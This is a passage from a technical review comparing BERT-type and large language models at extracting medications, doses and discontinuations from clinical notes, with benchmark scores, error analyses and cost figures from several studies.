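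### No separate scores for drugs

The supplement to Hu and colleagues' paper gives precision and recall for each source but no separate scores for drugs. Drugs make up 9% of the entities in the UT Physicians test notes and 18% in the i2b2 notes, so a model could be fairly poor at drug names and still score well overall. Links between drugs and their modifiers make up about 30% of all links in each set.

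A slightly earlier study found the opposite on medication text. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision*, Hsu and Roberts (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and PubMedBERT on equal numbers of n2c2 medication notes, from 3 to 50, and PubMedBERT scored 1.5 to 7.4 points higher. Llama scored 5 to 28 points higher at finding names and other identifying details. Hsu and Roberts suggest that PubMedBERT's biomedical training helps with medical terms and Llama's general training helps with everything else. Roberts also co-authored the Hu study, so careless baselines probably don't explain either result.

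Newer general models may have closed that gap. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five datasets, including the n2c2 medication notes, and it averaged a strict entity F1 of 0.896. Only a version of the same model with extra clinical training scored higher, at 0.898. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared BERT-type models with GPT-4o on a collection that includes drug names and side effects, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o scored highest, with an F1 of about 0.87. These scores are averages over many types of entity, so they don't show whether the gap has closed for drugs.

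Peng and colleagues also found that specialised models were better at extracting entities when trained to answer questions about a note instead of labelling each word. A standard BERT baseline may therefore understate what a small model can do.

### What kinds of errors they made

According to Hu and colleagues, the 70B Llama models missed fewer items than the smaller Llama models but added slightly more false ones. BERT missed more items and added more false ones than Llama, but it made fewer boundary errors, such as marking only "daily" in "twice daily".

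The finding that BERT made fewer boundary errors is hard to reconcile with the paper's scores. Relaxed matching should then have helped BERT less, but it raised BERT's entity score more than Llama 3 70B's on all four test sets. On the unseen notes, it cut Llama's lead from 7.4 points to 3.6, so about half of the lead came from disagreements over where an entity starts or ends.

For relations, the balance between missed and false links matters more than the F1 scores. On the unseen notes with relaxed matching, BERT found more of the true links than Llama 3 70B (recall of 0.849 against 0.804), but a much larger share of the links it reported were false (precision of 0.730 against 0.853). With about 3,600 links to find, BERT would have added roughly 1,100 false ones and Llama 500. Llama's balance is probably safer for a medication list, because staff can see that a dose field is blank, while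 a dose attached to the wrong drug looks like any other entry.

### Wrong labels and small gaps in score

Hu and colleagues checked 40 sentences per source by hand and found an annotation error rate of 7.5%, in which models had identified entities that the annotators missed. Scoring counts those correct answers as mistakes. Suppose some notes contain 1,000 entities and the annotators missed 75. A perfect system would return all 1,000, but its F1 would be 0.96 because only 925 would match the labels. A system that missed the same 75 as the annotators would score 1.00.

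If both models were equally likely to find the missed entities, wrong labels would lower both scores about equally. But a model that finds more of them loses more points, so the true difference could be larger or smaller than the measured 1.1 points (0.932 versus 0.921), or even reversed.

Disagreement among the annotators adds to the doubt. During training, the supervising annotator, a medical student, agreed with the other four at F1 scores of 0.754 to 0.825. Agreement presumably improved later, and a model can exceed human agreement by learning the habits that annotators share. Still, a seven-point spread between annotators makes a one-point gap between models look small. Hu and colleagues report that all of Llama's gains were statistically significant. But their test assumes that the labels are right, and it compared 1,000 random resamples of each model's results, a method that makes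 almost any gap significant with enough resampling.

The n2c2 medication labels have the same weakness. For *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (2025), Vedula, Gupta and colleagues had two medical students review 116 supposed false positives from a model that picked out medicines. The students found that the label was wrong in 63% of them. Correcting for this would raise a precision of 0.89 to about 0.96. They also found that the label was wrong in 21% of the supposed misses. Small differences between systems on this benchmark therefore deserve little weight.

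### Speed, memory and energy

Hu and colleagues ran all the models on Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB of memory. The table covers all 175 test notes, except for the time per note, which covers only the notes from UT Physicians.

| | BERT | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors needed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory in use | 66 GB | 73 GB | 146 GB |
| Energy | 0.03 kWh | 0.14 kWh | 0.81 kWh |
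| Time per note | 2.9 s | 11.6 s | 59.6 s |
| Processor time to train | 97 hours | 39 hours | 274 hours |

BERT was 5 to 28 times faster than the Llama models in elapsed time. The 70B models used two processors, so the largest difference in processor time is more than 50-fold. At the UT Physicians rates, a million notes would take BERT about 34 days, Llama 3 8B 134 days and Llama 3 70B almost two years.

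The memory figures make Llama look more efficient than it is, because the team processed notes in batches of 100 and memory use depends largely on batch size. BERT can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, and the team's free software package, Kiwi, includes a version that does. More surprisingly, Llama 3 8B took less time to train than BERT, because it needed 2 passes through the notes and BERT needed 20.

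A model's speed depends heavily on how it is run. Hsu and Roberts estimated that Llama 2 13B would need 727 days on one A100 to label the 59,652 discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, compared with 18 hours for PubMedBERT. At the speed Hu and colleagues measured for the same Llama model on MIMIC-III notes, the job would take about 23 days. Hsu and Roberts put eight worked examples in the prompt for every sentence, while Hu and colleagues used none and ran the notes in large batches.

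Small models were still much faster in 2026. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) estimates that general models running locally labelled 2 to 15 word pieces a second when prompted to find identifying details. It reports a measured speed of 2,744 word pieces a second for a small BERT-type model.

### When each model is the better choice

Hu and colleagues recommend BERT for hospitals that already have many labelled notes, and Llama for those that have few or that need to read records from elsewhere. They also favour BERT where a clinician is waiting for the answer, or where researchers have millions of notes to process. Among the Llama models, they suggest the 70B for hospitals with several A100 GPUs and the 8B for those with one.

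The advice seems sound, although the case for the 70B model is weak. On unseen notes it scored two points higher than the 8B model on entities and half a point higher on relations, but it took about five times as long to run and needed twice the hardware. A hospital would probably gain more by using the 8B model and spending the savings on labelling a few dozen of its own notes.

### Large models as annotators

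A hospital can also use the large model once, to label notes, and then train a small model on those labels for everyday use. This approach is called distillation, or weak supervision when the labels are known to be imperfect. Hsu and Roberts fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on a few hand-labelled notes and had it label the rest of the training set. They then trained PubMedBERT first on Llama's labels and then on the hand-labelled notes, so that the most reliable examples came last.

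With only three hand-labelled notes from the n2c2 medication set, the combined method reached an F1 of 0.775, compared with 0.656 for PubMedBERT trained on those notes alone and 0.625 for the fine-tuned Llama. With ten notes the combined method reached 0.801, and with 50 it came within 2.2 points of a PubMedBERT trained on the full hand-labelled set. Once a hospital has enough hand-labelled notes of its own, adding machine labels can make results worse. On a separate test of dates and durations, training on 50 hand-labelled notes worked slightly better without the machine labels.

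Vedula and colleagues used stronger annotators, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and pooled the medicines that either model found. They trained BioBERT on these pooled labels and compared it with a BioBERT trained on human labels, scoring both on individual words in the n2c2 test notes.

| Medicines | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| BioBERT trained on their labels | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
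| BioBERT trained on human labels | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The small model outscored its teacher models, but it missed 15% of the medicine words that humans had labelled, about twice as many as the version trained on human labels. The two versions' F1 scores differed by only four points, which understates the difference in missed words. In a test on only ten notes from Stanford's hospitals, the small model had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.82.

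How much a small model saves depends on which large model it replaces. The small one cost about $190 per million notes, against $15,900 for GPT-4o at December 2024 prices but only $460 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A hospital that can send its notes to a cheap hosted model saves little money by training its own, although it may still want the speed or prefer to keep records on its own machines. *SHIELD* (2026) describes a larger version of the method, used to remove identifying details, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled about 13,000 notes to train small models. For medicines, Vedula and colleagues' model finds only the names, and does not link doses to drugs or recognise when a drug has been ruled out.

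## General and medically tuned models extracting complete prescriptions

Hu and colleagues split extraction into two steps and supplied the correct drugs for the second. In *Medication information extraction using local large language models*, Richter-Pechanski, Seiferling and colleagues (2025) trained generative models to extract complete prescriptions in one pass. The model reads a paragraph of a doctor's letter and returns every drug in it with its strength, frequency, reason and other attributes. Privacy rules at Heidelberg University Hospital prohibited cloud services, so the team used models it could run on its own machines. These were Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OpenBioLLM, a medically tuned model, with 8 billion. Richter-Pechański's doctoral thesis, *On-Premise Medical Information Extraction from German Doctor’s Letters under Clinical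 Constraints* (2026), reports the experiments in full.

The English text was the n2c2 discharge summaries. The German text was CARDIO:DE, a set of 500 letters from the hospital's cardiology department, 400 for training and 100 for testing.

### Fixing the format of the answer

The prompt defines a record in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Each drug has one field per attribute, with a short description and sample values such as "100 mg". The model must list drugs in the order they appear and number any that appear twice. One example in the thesis is "Metoprolol 50mg IV once, then transitioned to PO twice daily for hypertension control" (IV means into a vein and PO means by mouth). The correct record lists metoprolol, a strength of 50mg, the routes IV and PO, the frequencies "once" and "twice daily", and hypertension control as the reason.

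This makes the reply easy to process but loses some of the meaning. No field connects "twice daily" to the oral route, or shows that the injection is over and the tablets continue.

Although the prompt only requests the format, Llama broke it in at most 0.2% of replies without fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned the models with the same resource-efficient method as Hu and colleagues. The 8B model needed 14 GB of graphics memory and the 70B model needed 48 GB, which fits on a single large graphics processor.

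### Scores in English and German

These are lenient micro F1 scores for complete drug-attribute-value combinations.

| System | English, zero-shot | English, fine-tuned | German, zero-shot | German, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.616 | 0.912 | 0.054 | 0.882 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.768 | 0.917 | 0.710 | 0.889 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | too malformed to score | 0.91 | too malformed to score | 0.07 |
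| Winner of the 2018 challenge | – | 0.891 | – | – |
| medBERT.de, a German medical BERT | – | – | – | 0.741 |

Without fine-tuning, Llama 8B found 68% of the true items in German, but its precision was 0.03, or about 32 wrong items for every correct one, because it reported medication in nearly every paragraph. The 70B model did far better. After fine-tuning, its lead shrank to less than one point in both languages, so a hospital with labelled letters for fine-tuning gains little from the larger model.

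Fine-tuning helped most with the attributes that earlier systems had extracted poorly. The table gives scores for English, including those of a 2021 system that El-allaly and colleagues built on SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers.

| Attribute | 2018 winner | SciBERT, entities supplied | Llama 70B, zero-shot | Llama 70B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.879 | 0.962 |
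| Frequency | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.874 | 0.953 |
| Duration | 0.785 | 0.822 | 0.547 | 0.860 |
| Reason | 0.579 | 0.780 | 0.531 | 0.821 |
| Adverse event | 0.476 | 0.646 | 0.374 | 0.728 |

On strength and frequency, which determine how much of a drug the patient takes, the 2018 system still scored slightly higher.

### How firm the lead over earlier systems is

SciBERT scored 0.913 overall, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama models, but it was given the entities. Llama 70B beat the 2018 winner, an end-to-end system, by 2.6 points.

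Llama 70B's 2.6-point lead in English is plausible but not proven, because it depends on a different scoring method. Language models count characters badly, so the team left the position of each item out of the record and wrote its own scoring program. It also converted Llama's output to the challenge's format and ran the official program, which gave an F1 of only 0.68 for relations. The conversion failed on 13.3% of the true relations, but that would explain only about seven points of the 24-point drop. Some of the rest presumably comes from values that occur twice in a paragraph, where the converter could pick the wrong occurrence.

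The German result is firmer, since the team trained medBERT.de on the same letters and the gap was 14 points. (The thesis puts it at four points in the text, but the scores in its table differ by 14.)

### A second model to judge disputed answers

Some of Llama's apparent errors were only differences in wording. In one letter the annotators gave "Antiphospholipid syndrome" as the reason for warfarin, and Llama returned the abbreviation "APLS" from the same sentence. For such disagreements, the team gave another general model, Mistral Large, the paragraph and both answers, and asked whether the answers were clinically similar. Accepting Mistral's judgements raised Llama 70B's F1 to 0.928 in English and 0.897 in German.

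This tool can score extractions but can't protect patients, because it needs the correct answer for comparison and a hospital doesn't have one for a new letter. Mistral also reviewed only disagreements, so its verdicts could raise the score but never lower it.

A clinical expert reviewed 149 of the English verdicts and agreed with 94% of the "similar" ones but only 44% of the "not similar" ones. When the expert disagreed, it was often because they would have accepted more of Llama's answers, so the English correction is probably sound, and perhaps too small. The German correction is more doubtful, because an example in the German prompt labels "eye drops" and "BP control" as similar reasons for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

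The abstract of *Medication information extraction using local large language models* reports gains of 10% on adverse events and 6% on reasons, but those figures include Mistral's corrections, which the SciBERT system did not get. Without the corrections, the gains are 8.2 and 4.1 points.

### Word-level attributions

The team also used Shapley values to try to show which words in a letter led to each answer. A Shapley value estimates how much a word raises or lowers the probability of each piece of the output. The software calculates it by removing words in many combinations and averaging the changes in probability.

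One test paragraph listed "Amlodipine 5 mg" and "Lisinopril 5 mg". The first "5 mg" had the most influence on the strength the model extracted for amlodipine, and the second had the most influence on the strength for lisinopril, so the model apparently linked each dose to the right drug instead of copying the same text twice.

Llama 8B wrongly left the adverse-event field empty for a letter saying that doctors had paused the antibiotic tetracycline because it might have caused the patient's kidney problem. The words for the kidney problem had a negative influence on that choice, and the probability of an empty field was down to 61%. Across 42 missed adverse events, the relevant words had an average influence of −0.17 on the empty answer, compared with almost zero on other empty fields.

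Richter-Pechański proposes showing such cases to doctors as possible omissions. This could be valuable, since reviewers rarely notice what is missing from a list. But the analysis started from known misses, so it doesn't show how many correctly empty fields would also trigger a warning. Attributions show which words influenced an answer, but they can look reasonable even when the answer is wrong.

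### Anticoagulants in older letters

Richter-Pechański also ran the German 70B model on unlabelled letters from 2012 to see which anticoagulants patients took, and reviewed 86 paragraphs by hand. In 28 of them, the model had returned only a general term such as "anticoagulation" as the drug. One of these letters said "anticoagulation with Marcumar", and the model missed the drug name. Of the 58 paragraphs where the model named a drug, its output led to the right class of anticoagulant in 53, but only 46 described current treatment. The extracted record, like the n2c2 labels, has no field to show whether treatment is current.

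### Why OpenBioLLM failed

After fine-tuning, OpenBioLLM followed the format in both languages. In English it did no better than Llama 8B, which is consistent with the gain of only 0.002 that Peng and colleagues got from a clinically trained Llama. In German its records were correctly formatted but full of hallucinations.

Richter-Pechański suggests that medical training may have weakened Llama's ability to produce structured output, but calls this hypothetical because the experiments did not isolate that effect. The models also differed in base model and listed languages. The thesis describes OpenBioLLM as a version of Llama 3.1, but according to Hugging Face's *Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B* page, its developer, Saama AI Labs, built it on the earlier Llama 3. That page lists only English, while Hugging Face's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* page lists German among eight supported languages. The OpenBioLLM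 page also warns that performance drops unless prompts follow Llama 3's exact chat format, so incorrectly formatted prompts could have contributed to the malformed JSON.

The fine-tuned OpenBioLLM's F1 of 0.07 may point to a fault in how the team trained or prompted it. A weaker grasp of German doesn't seem enough to explain the score, because the model also scored only 0.10 on drug strengths, and "5 mg" looks the same in German and English. Llama 8B had been just as bad before fine-tuning, and 400 letters were enough to fix it. Fine-tuning the original Llama 3 8B on the same letters would help to separate these explanations.

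Medical models can learn to extract entities from German text. In *Adaption and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* (2025), Spiegel, Yimam and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 billion parameters, including the medical model Meditron. After fine-tuning, the models invented between 0 and 3 entities on one German test set, down from as many as 156. Meditron improved the most, but it had started from a version with no chat training and still did worse than the general model Mistral.

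OpenBioLLM's developers report an average of 72.5% on nine sets of biomedical questions, against 66% for GPT-3.5. High scores on such questions are a poor guide to whether a model can copy a prescription into a form. The developers advise against using the model in patient care.

### Doctors' preferences in the CLEVER study

Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) favoured medical tuning in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*. The study comes from John Snow Labs, which sells language models and software for healthcare. It compared two of the company's own medical models with GPT-4o. Three doctors saw the answers in random order without knowing which model had written them. They could prefer one, call them equal or reject them all.

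When judging factuality in clinical information extraction, the doctors preferred the company's 8-billion-parameter model in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%, and were neutral in 33%. If each of the roughly 125 extraction cases counted once, that would be about 44 cases for the company's model and 30 for GPT-4o, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

"Extraction" here meant answering questions about a note, such as what a bone marrow smear had found. The doctors did not compare medication lists. Their preferences also don't show how many errors each model made, since a doctor may prefer one of two wrong answers, or choose between two correct answers because one is shorter. Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their models to be brief, which may explain the lead on conciseness.

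The doctors' judgments of factuality barely agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, single-rater agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.14, depending on the formula. The paper is also inconsistent about the doctors' independence, describing them as employees in one place and external hires in another. The result is weak evidence that a small medical model can give answers doctors like as much as GPT-4o's. It doesn't show that medical training was the reason, because the study did not include the same model without that training.

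### Gemma and MedGemma on opioid-treatment prescriptions

Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*, did make that comparison. They tested Google's general Gemma 3 and its medical counterpart MedGemma at two sizes, along with Qwen models, on 10,369 prescriptions from five rural US clinics. (The abstract also lists Llama, but the results do not include it.) The drugs treat opioid addiction, and the aim was to calculate how many days each prescription covered:

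days covered = (refills + 1) × duration

If the duration is missing, the software divides the total quantity by the daily quantity. One prescription was for 84 tablets, one every eight hours, with no refills, which is three a day for 28 days.

The team did not fine-tune the models but forced their output into a fixed format. The team presents this approach as a way to avoid custom work for each clinic, although the prompts still specify which column of each clinic's records to read.

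Coverage is the share of prescriptions for which the software could match the output to the right patient, date and drug. Accuracy is the share of these matched prescriptions that had every value correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of all prescriptions that were extracted correctly.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | All prescriptions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4% | 93.0% | 87% |
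| MedGemma 27B | 93.1% | 92.2% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.0% | 91.1% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.5% | 78.0% | 51% |
| MedGemma 4B | 34.3% | 68.1% | 23% |

Medical training was associated with a 16-point gain in the larger model and a 28-point loss in the smaller one. The larger MedGemma may have matched more prescriptions because its training data included health records in FHIR format, which resemble the clinics' lists of fields and values. But Qwen2.5 did as well with no known medical training, so switching to another general model would have brought the same improvement.

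Coverage depended as much on the clinic as on the model. Qwen3 4B covered 95% of prescriptions at one clinic and 2% at another. Qwen2.5, the best model overall, covered only 52% at a clinic where Qwen3 32B covered 94%. A hospital choosing between a general and a medical model would learn more from testing both on a few hundred of its own prescriptions than from comparing their average results.

Some errors came from the prescriptions themselves. Models often mishandled Vivitrol because it is injected monthly rather than taken in a daily quantity. Software that counted one injection as one day's supply would show a patient on continuous treatment as untreated for most of the month. Models also read "250 g" as 250 tablets a day. At one clinic, about 20% of records lacked key entries, and the team filled the gaps with typical values for the same drug. That is reasonable for estimating treatment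 across a population, but doing it in an individual patient's record would mean making up a dose.

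## Telling current medicines from stopped and changed ones

A drug may appear in a note because the patient is taking it, because the patient refused it, or because a doctor stopped it, raised the dose or only considered prescribing it. In the 2012 letters that Richter-Pechański reviewed, Llama sometimes extracted the right anticoagulant from a paragraph that did not describe current treatment.

One of the most detailed public tests of this problem is the Contextualized Medication Event Dataset (CMED), which the 2022 n2c2 challenge used. It has 500 clinical notes containing 9,012 drug mentions, and software has to process them in three steps:

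1. Find each drug name.
2. Decide whether the note discusses a change to that drug. The possible answers are change, no change and undetermined.
3. Give each change five labels: the action, when it happens, how certain it is, who initiated it, and whether the note negates it.

These are the correct labels for some short examples.

| Sentence | Action | Time | Certainty | Initiator | Negated | Taking it now? |
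|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Continues apixaban." | no change | – | – | – | – | yes |
| "I stopped her apixaban in March." | stop | past | certain | physician | no | no |
| "Raise lisinopril to 20 mg today." | increase | present | certain | physician | no | yes, at a new dose |
| "She refuses to take a statin." | start | present | certain | patient | yes | no |
| "We will add metoprolol if the scan shows a weak heart." | start | future | conditional | physician | no | not yet |

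The refusal follows a labelled example in *Generative Large Language Models Are All-purpose Text Analytics Engines*, by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023). The refused drug and the drug that the doctor is only considering both have the action label "start", so software that kept only that label and discarded the other four would put both drugs on the patient's list.

Some medication mentions need two sets of labels. Ramachandran and colleagues give the example of a seven-day course of the antibiotic Keflex, which needs one set for a start in the present and another for a stop in the future. A medication list built from the start labels alone would still show Keflex months later.

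### GatorTron's scores on the three steps

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Medication Information Extraction Using Transformer-based Deep Learning Architectures*, fine-tuned six models on CMED. The best was the 345-million-parameter version of GatorTron, which is far smaller than the 8.9-billion-parameter version. The last column shows the score on the test notes for a program that always gives the most common answer.

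| Judgement | GatorTron | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the drug (F1) | 0.9828 | – |
| Change, no change or undetermined (F1) | 0.9379 | 0.7437 |
| Action (accuracy) | 0.8862 | 0.3910 |
| Time (accuracy) | 0.8503 | 0.5164 |
| Certainty (accuracy) | 0.9102 | 0.8388 |
| Initiator (accuracy) | 0.9371 | 0.9284 |
| Negation (accuracy) | 0.9790 | 0.9821 |
| Average of the five labels | 0.9126 | 0.7313 |

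GatorTron did slightly worse on negation than a program that always answered "not negated". Only 6 of the 335 changes in the test notes are negated, so this score shows almost nothing about how the model handles refused drugs. The initiator score is not much more informative, because physicians initiated 93% of the changes. GatorTron's two lowest scores, for action and time, are the main measures of its ability.

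The 0.9379 for the second step obscures a more worrying weakness in recognising actual changes. About three-quarters of the drug mentions involve no change, and GatorTron did very well on those, with an F1 of 0.965. Its recall for actual changes was 0.867, so it missed about 45 of the 335. If a missed change is a stop and the software returns "no change", the drug will look like one the patient still takes.

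When Chen and colleagues ran all three steps in sequence, overall accuracy was only 0.6178. This is roughly the expected result if a change counted as correct only when GatorTron found the drug, detected the change and assigned all five labels correctly. About 54% of changes would meet that standard if errors were independent, and more would if errors were clustered.

Clinical pre-training seemed to help a lot in this study, though the general baseline may have been poorly trained. RoBERTa, a general model similar to BERT, had an F1 of 0.876 for finding drugs, and a version trained further on MIMIC notes reached 0.982. But in a 2025 comparison on the same dataset, a smaller RoBERTa came within three points of the best clinical model.

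### Why the best model in 2025 got only 31% fully right

That comparison, *Systematic Comparative Analysis of Large Pretrained Language Models* (Abdul-Quddoos, Dong and Qian, 2025), tested six BERT-type models. Surprisingly, ordinary BERT did best on the last step, ahead of the clinical versions. It got all five labels right for 31% of the changes it labelled and 29% of all the changes in the test notes.

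Part of the gap between 31% and GatorTron's 91% comes from scoring. The 31% is the share of changes with all five labels right, while the 91% is an average over separate labels. When each label was scored separately, BERT's F1 was 0.739. If GatorTron's errors were independent across labels, it would get all five right for about 63% of changes.

The rest probably comes mostly from training. Abdul-Quddoos and colleagues fine-tuned their models for the first two steps. For the third, they left each model unchanged and trained only support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on the numbers it produced for each drug. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GatorTron itself to predict the labels, so it could learn which words around a drug mattered.

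A program that always answered "start, past, certain, physician, not negated" would score about 0.73 label by label. BERT scored barely higher, and the other five models scored lower, including BioBERT at 0.691, the two clinical versions of BERT at 0.664 and 0.647, and RoBERTa at 0.393. BERT's lead over the clinical versions is therefore weak evidence on whether a hospital should prefer general pre-training. When Abdul-Quddoos and colleagues did fine-tune the models, the clinical ones scored higher, by about two points for finding drugs and four for recognising changes.

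### Several drugs in one sentence

About 78% of the drug mentions in CMED's training notes share a sentence with another drug, according to Ramachandran and colleagues. In roughly 36% of these multi-drug sentences, the drugs need different labels. For example, a model that classifies "Stop warfarin and start apixaban" as a whole could easily give both anticoagulants the same label.

Ramachandran and colleagues marked each drug with special symbols so that BERT could build a separate representation of it from the surrounding words. This raised F1 by 11 points overall compared with the first published CMED system, and by 21 points for drugs that share a sentence but have different labels. They left out negation because it had too few examples to be useful.

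### Generative models on the same judgement

In a 2023 paper, Peng and colleagues tested GatorTronGPT on CMED. This model is generative but not general-purpose. It was trained on 277 billion words, 82 billion of them from clinical notes. The researchers kept the model fixed and used CMED's labelled notes to train a "soft prompt", a set of numbers put before the text instead of a written instruction.

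| Model | Change or no change, F1 | Five context labels, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.9379 | 0.9126 |
| GatorTronGPT, 20 billion parameters | 0.9346 | 0.8941 |
| GatorTronGPT, 5 billion parameters | 0.9332 | 0.8937 |

The larger GatorTronGPT has almost sixty times as many parameters as this GatorTron, but it did no better on medication changes and slightly worse on context. Its advantage is that a hospital can keep one model for many tasks and swap only the prompt, although training each prompt still requires labelled notes.

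No general-purpose model seems to have a published score on CMED's five context labels. *Medical Data Augmentation via ChatGPT* (2023) used ChatGPT only to write extra training sentences for other models. The closest evidence comes from *Scalable Medication Extraction and Discontinuation Identification from Electronic Health Records* (Shao, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 generative models on three sets of health records.

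Without worked examples, GPT-4o had the highest average F1 scores: 94.0% for finding medicines, 78.1% for recognising discontinued ones, and 72.7% for doing both. Llama 3.1 70B was close behind and beat GPT-4o on some datasets. On the combined task, it scored 76.2% on one dataset but 60.2% on another. Medically tuned models did worse than the best general ones. Worked examples generally helped, but asking for step-by-step reasoning gave inconsistent gains.

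So general models, like GatorTron, found drugs much more reliably than they judged each drug's status. The size of the gap is hard to compare across studies because researchers define "stopped" differently. Agrawal and colleagues, for instance, counted a drug on temporary hold as discontinued.

### A specialised model in use at a Hungarian hospital

*Granular by design* (Berzi, Berényi and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised model that finds a drug and classifies its status in one pass. The team fine-tuned huBERT, a Hungarian BERT, on 6,000 inpatient documents from the University of Debrecen containing 92,992 drug mentions. The model now processes over 700,000 documents a year, and a year's worth takes about three and a half hours.

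| Label | Mentions | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 83,990 | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| Stopped or not taken | 4,735 | 0.810 | 0.820 |
| Linked to an adverse event | 2,101 | 0.681 | 0.689 |
| Allergy | 2,166 | 0.913 | 0.900 |

The overall F1 was 0.944, but 90% of the mentions were in the "current" category. The model missed or mislabelled almost one in five drugs that the patient had stopped or did not take. Training it more often on documents with rarer labels raised the F1 for stopped drugs by only one point.

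Berzi and colleagues attribute most errors to varied wording, implied negation and context spread over a long passage. The software also reads text in overlapping windows of only 128 word pieces, which makes long passages harder to interpret.

Even the 0.958 needs careful interpretation, because annotators also used the "current" label for drugs that the patient had taken in the past and drugs that a doctor had only recommended, leaving later software to separate them. This works for research on which drugs appear in records, but a ward that copied these drugs into a medication list would add some that the patient had never taken.

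### Drug discontinuations in Estonia

Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, searched the records of 10% of Estonia's population from 2012 to 2019 for the reasons why treatment with diabetes drugs or lipid-lowering drugs (mainly statins) had stopped.

The team first used pharmacy purchases to identify discontinued drugs. They counted a drug as discontinued if a patient bought it and then did not buy it again for a year, even if the patient switched to a similar one. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B the case histories that doctors had written in the year after the last purchase, about 51,000 in all. They prompted the model in English, with ten worked examples, to give the drug, the reason for stopping and the phrase that described it. They ran the model on their own secure machines.

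Llama found 625 case histories with a reason for stopping a diabetes drug and 233 for statins. Medical experts checked 100 of each.

| Measure | Diabetes drugs | Statins |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, discontinuation phrase | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Precision, reason | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Estimated recall, reason (95% interval) | 0.91 (0.65–1.00) | 0.82 (0.57–0.97) |
| Category of reason, F1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Who stopped the drug, F1 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

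The recall estimates are very uncertain because they depend on three missed reasons in 200 notes. GPT-4o categorised the reasons about as well as Llama did, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.81. GPT-4o received only the short reasons, because sending longer passages to an outside company could have exposed patients' details.

Llama had the most trouble identifying who had stopped the drug, which the error analysis attributes to phrases such as "statins - stopped" that leave out the person. The notes may not contain the answer, and the two experts did not always agree. For diabetes drugs, Llama agreed with an expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.69 for both, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For statins, Llama's agreement with an expert was clearly lower, at 0.45 compared with 0.65 between the experts.

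These are good results for a general model working in Estonian, but they do not show that Llama can tell a stopped drug from a current one, because Šuvalov and colleagues had already used purchase records to identify the stopped drugs. They counted complaints such as "caused diarrhea" as reasons for stopping even when the note did not mention a stop. Without the purchase data, the same rule would mark metformin as stopped for patients who had diarrhoea but kept taking it. The team intends the method for studying populations, not for decisions about individual patients.

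An earlier study, *Using Large Language Models to Detect and Understand Drug Discontinuation Events* (Trevena, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), tested whether general models could themselves detect that someone had stopped a medicine. The models judged whether each of 1,000 patients' comments on the health forum MedHelp implied "Person stopped taking medication". Of these comments, 107 described a stop. BART, a small general model, missed 6.5% of the 107 and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the rest. Because most comments did not describe a stop, even this low rate of false alarms meant that about one in five of the comments BART flagged was flagged wrongly.

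### When clinic notes and the structured history disagree

Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History*, show why it is difficult to check a model's output against the medication table in a hospital's own record system. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, they used Qwen2.5 32B to propose drug names from passages in clinic notes, and ordinary code to convert these to standard labels. They then looked for each of the 27,552 resulting mentions in the same patient's structured medication history.

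| How closely the entry had to match | Mentions with a match |
|---|---|
| Same drug label, same visit | 16.7% |
| Same label, ingredient or broad drug class, same visit | 54.9% |
| Same label, ingredient or broad drug class, within 30 days | 90.2% |
| Same label, ingredient or broad drug class, at any time | 95.9% |

Agreement between the notes and the medication table ranges from almost none by the strictest measure to almost complete by the loosest, and both results are misleading. The strict figure is too low because a visit's note may record a drug that was added to the table a week later. The loosest measure matches drugs by class, so it could count apixaban in the note and warfarin in the table as a match, even though a pharmacist may need to find that discrepancy.

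Many apparent disagreements were problems with names. In a sample of 100 mentions that had no match under a stricter method, reviewers attributed 80 to the software's failure to map the drug in the note to a standard code. Another 6 came from gaps in the structured history and 7 from errors in extraction or the reference labels. Only 7 looked like medication information that existed in the note alone. (Jiang and colleagues later corrected the reference, so these proportions may have changed.)

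An audit of 1,000 random mentions is more directly relevant to medication status, though reviewers could evaluate only 582 of them. The drug label was right for 92% of those, but the action label, such as start, stop or hold, was right for only 53%. The team asked Qwen only for drug names, so the action figure does not measure its performance. The audit records also do not show that independent human reviewers made the decisions. Still, a system that gets the action right only about half the time could not safely update a medication list.

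### Which errors could harm a patient

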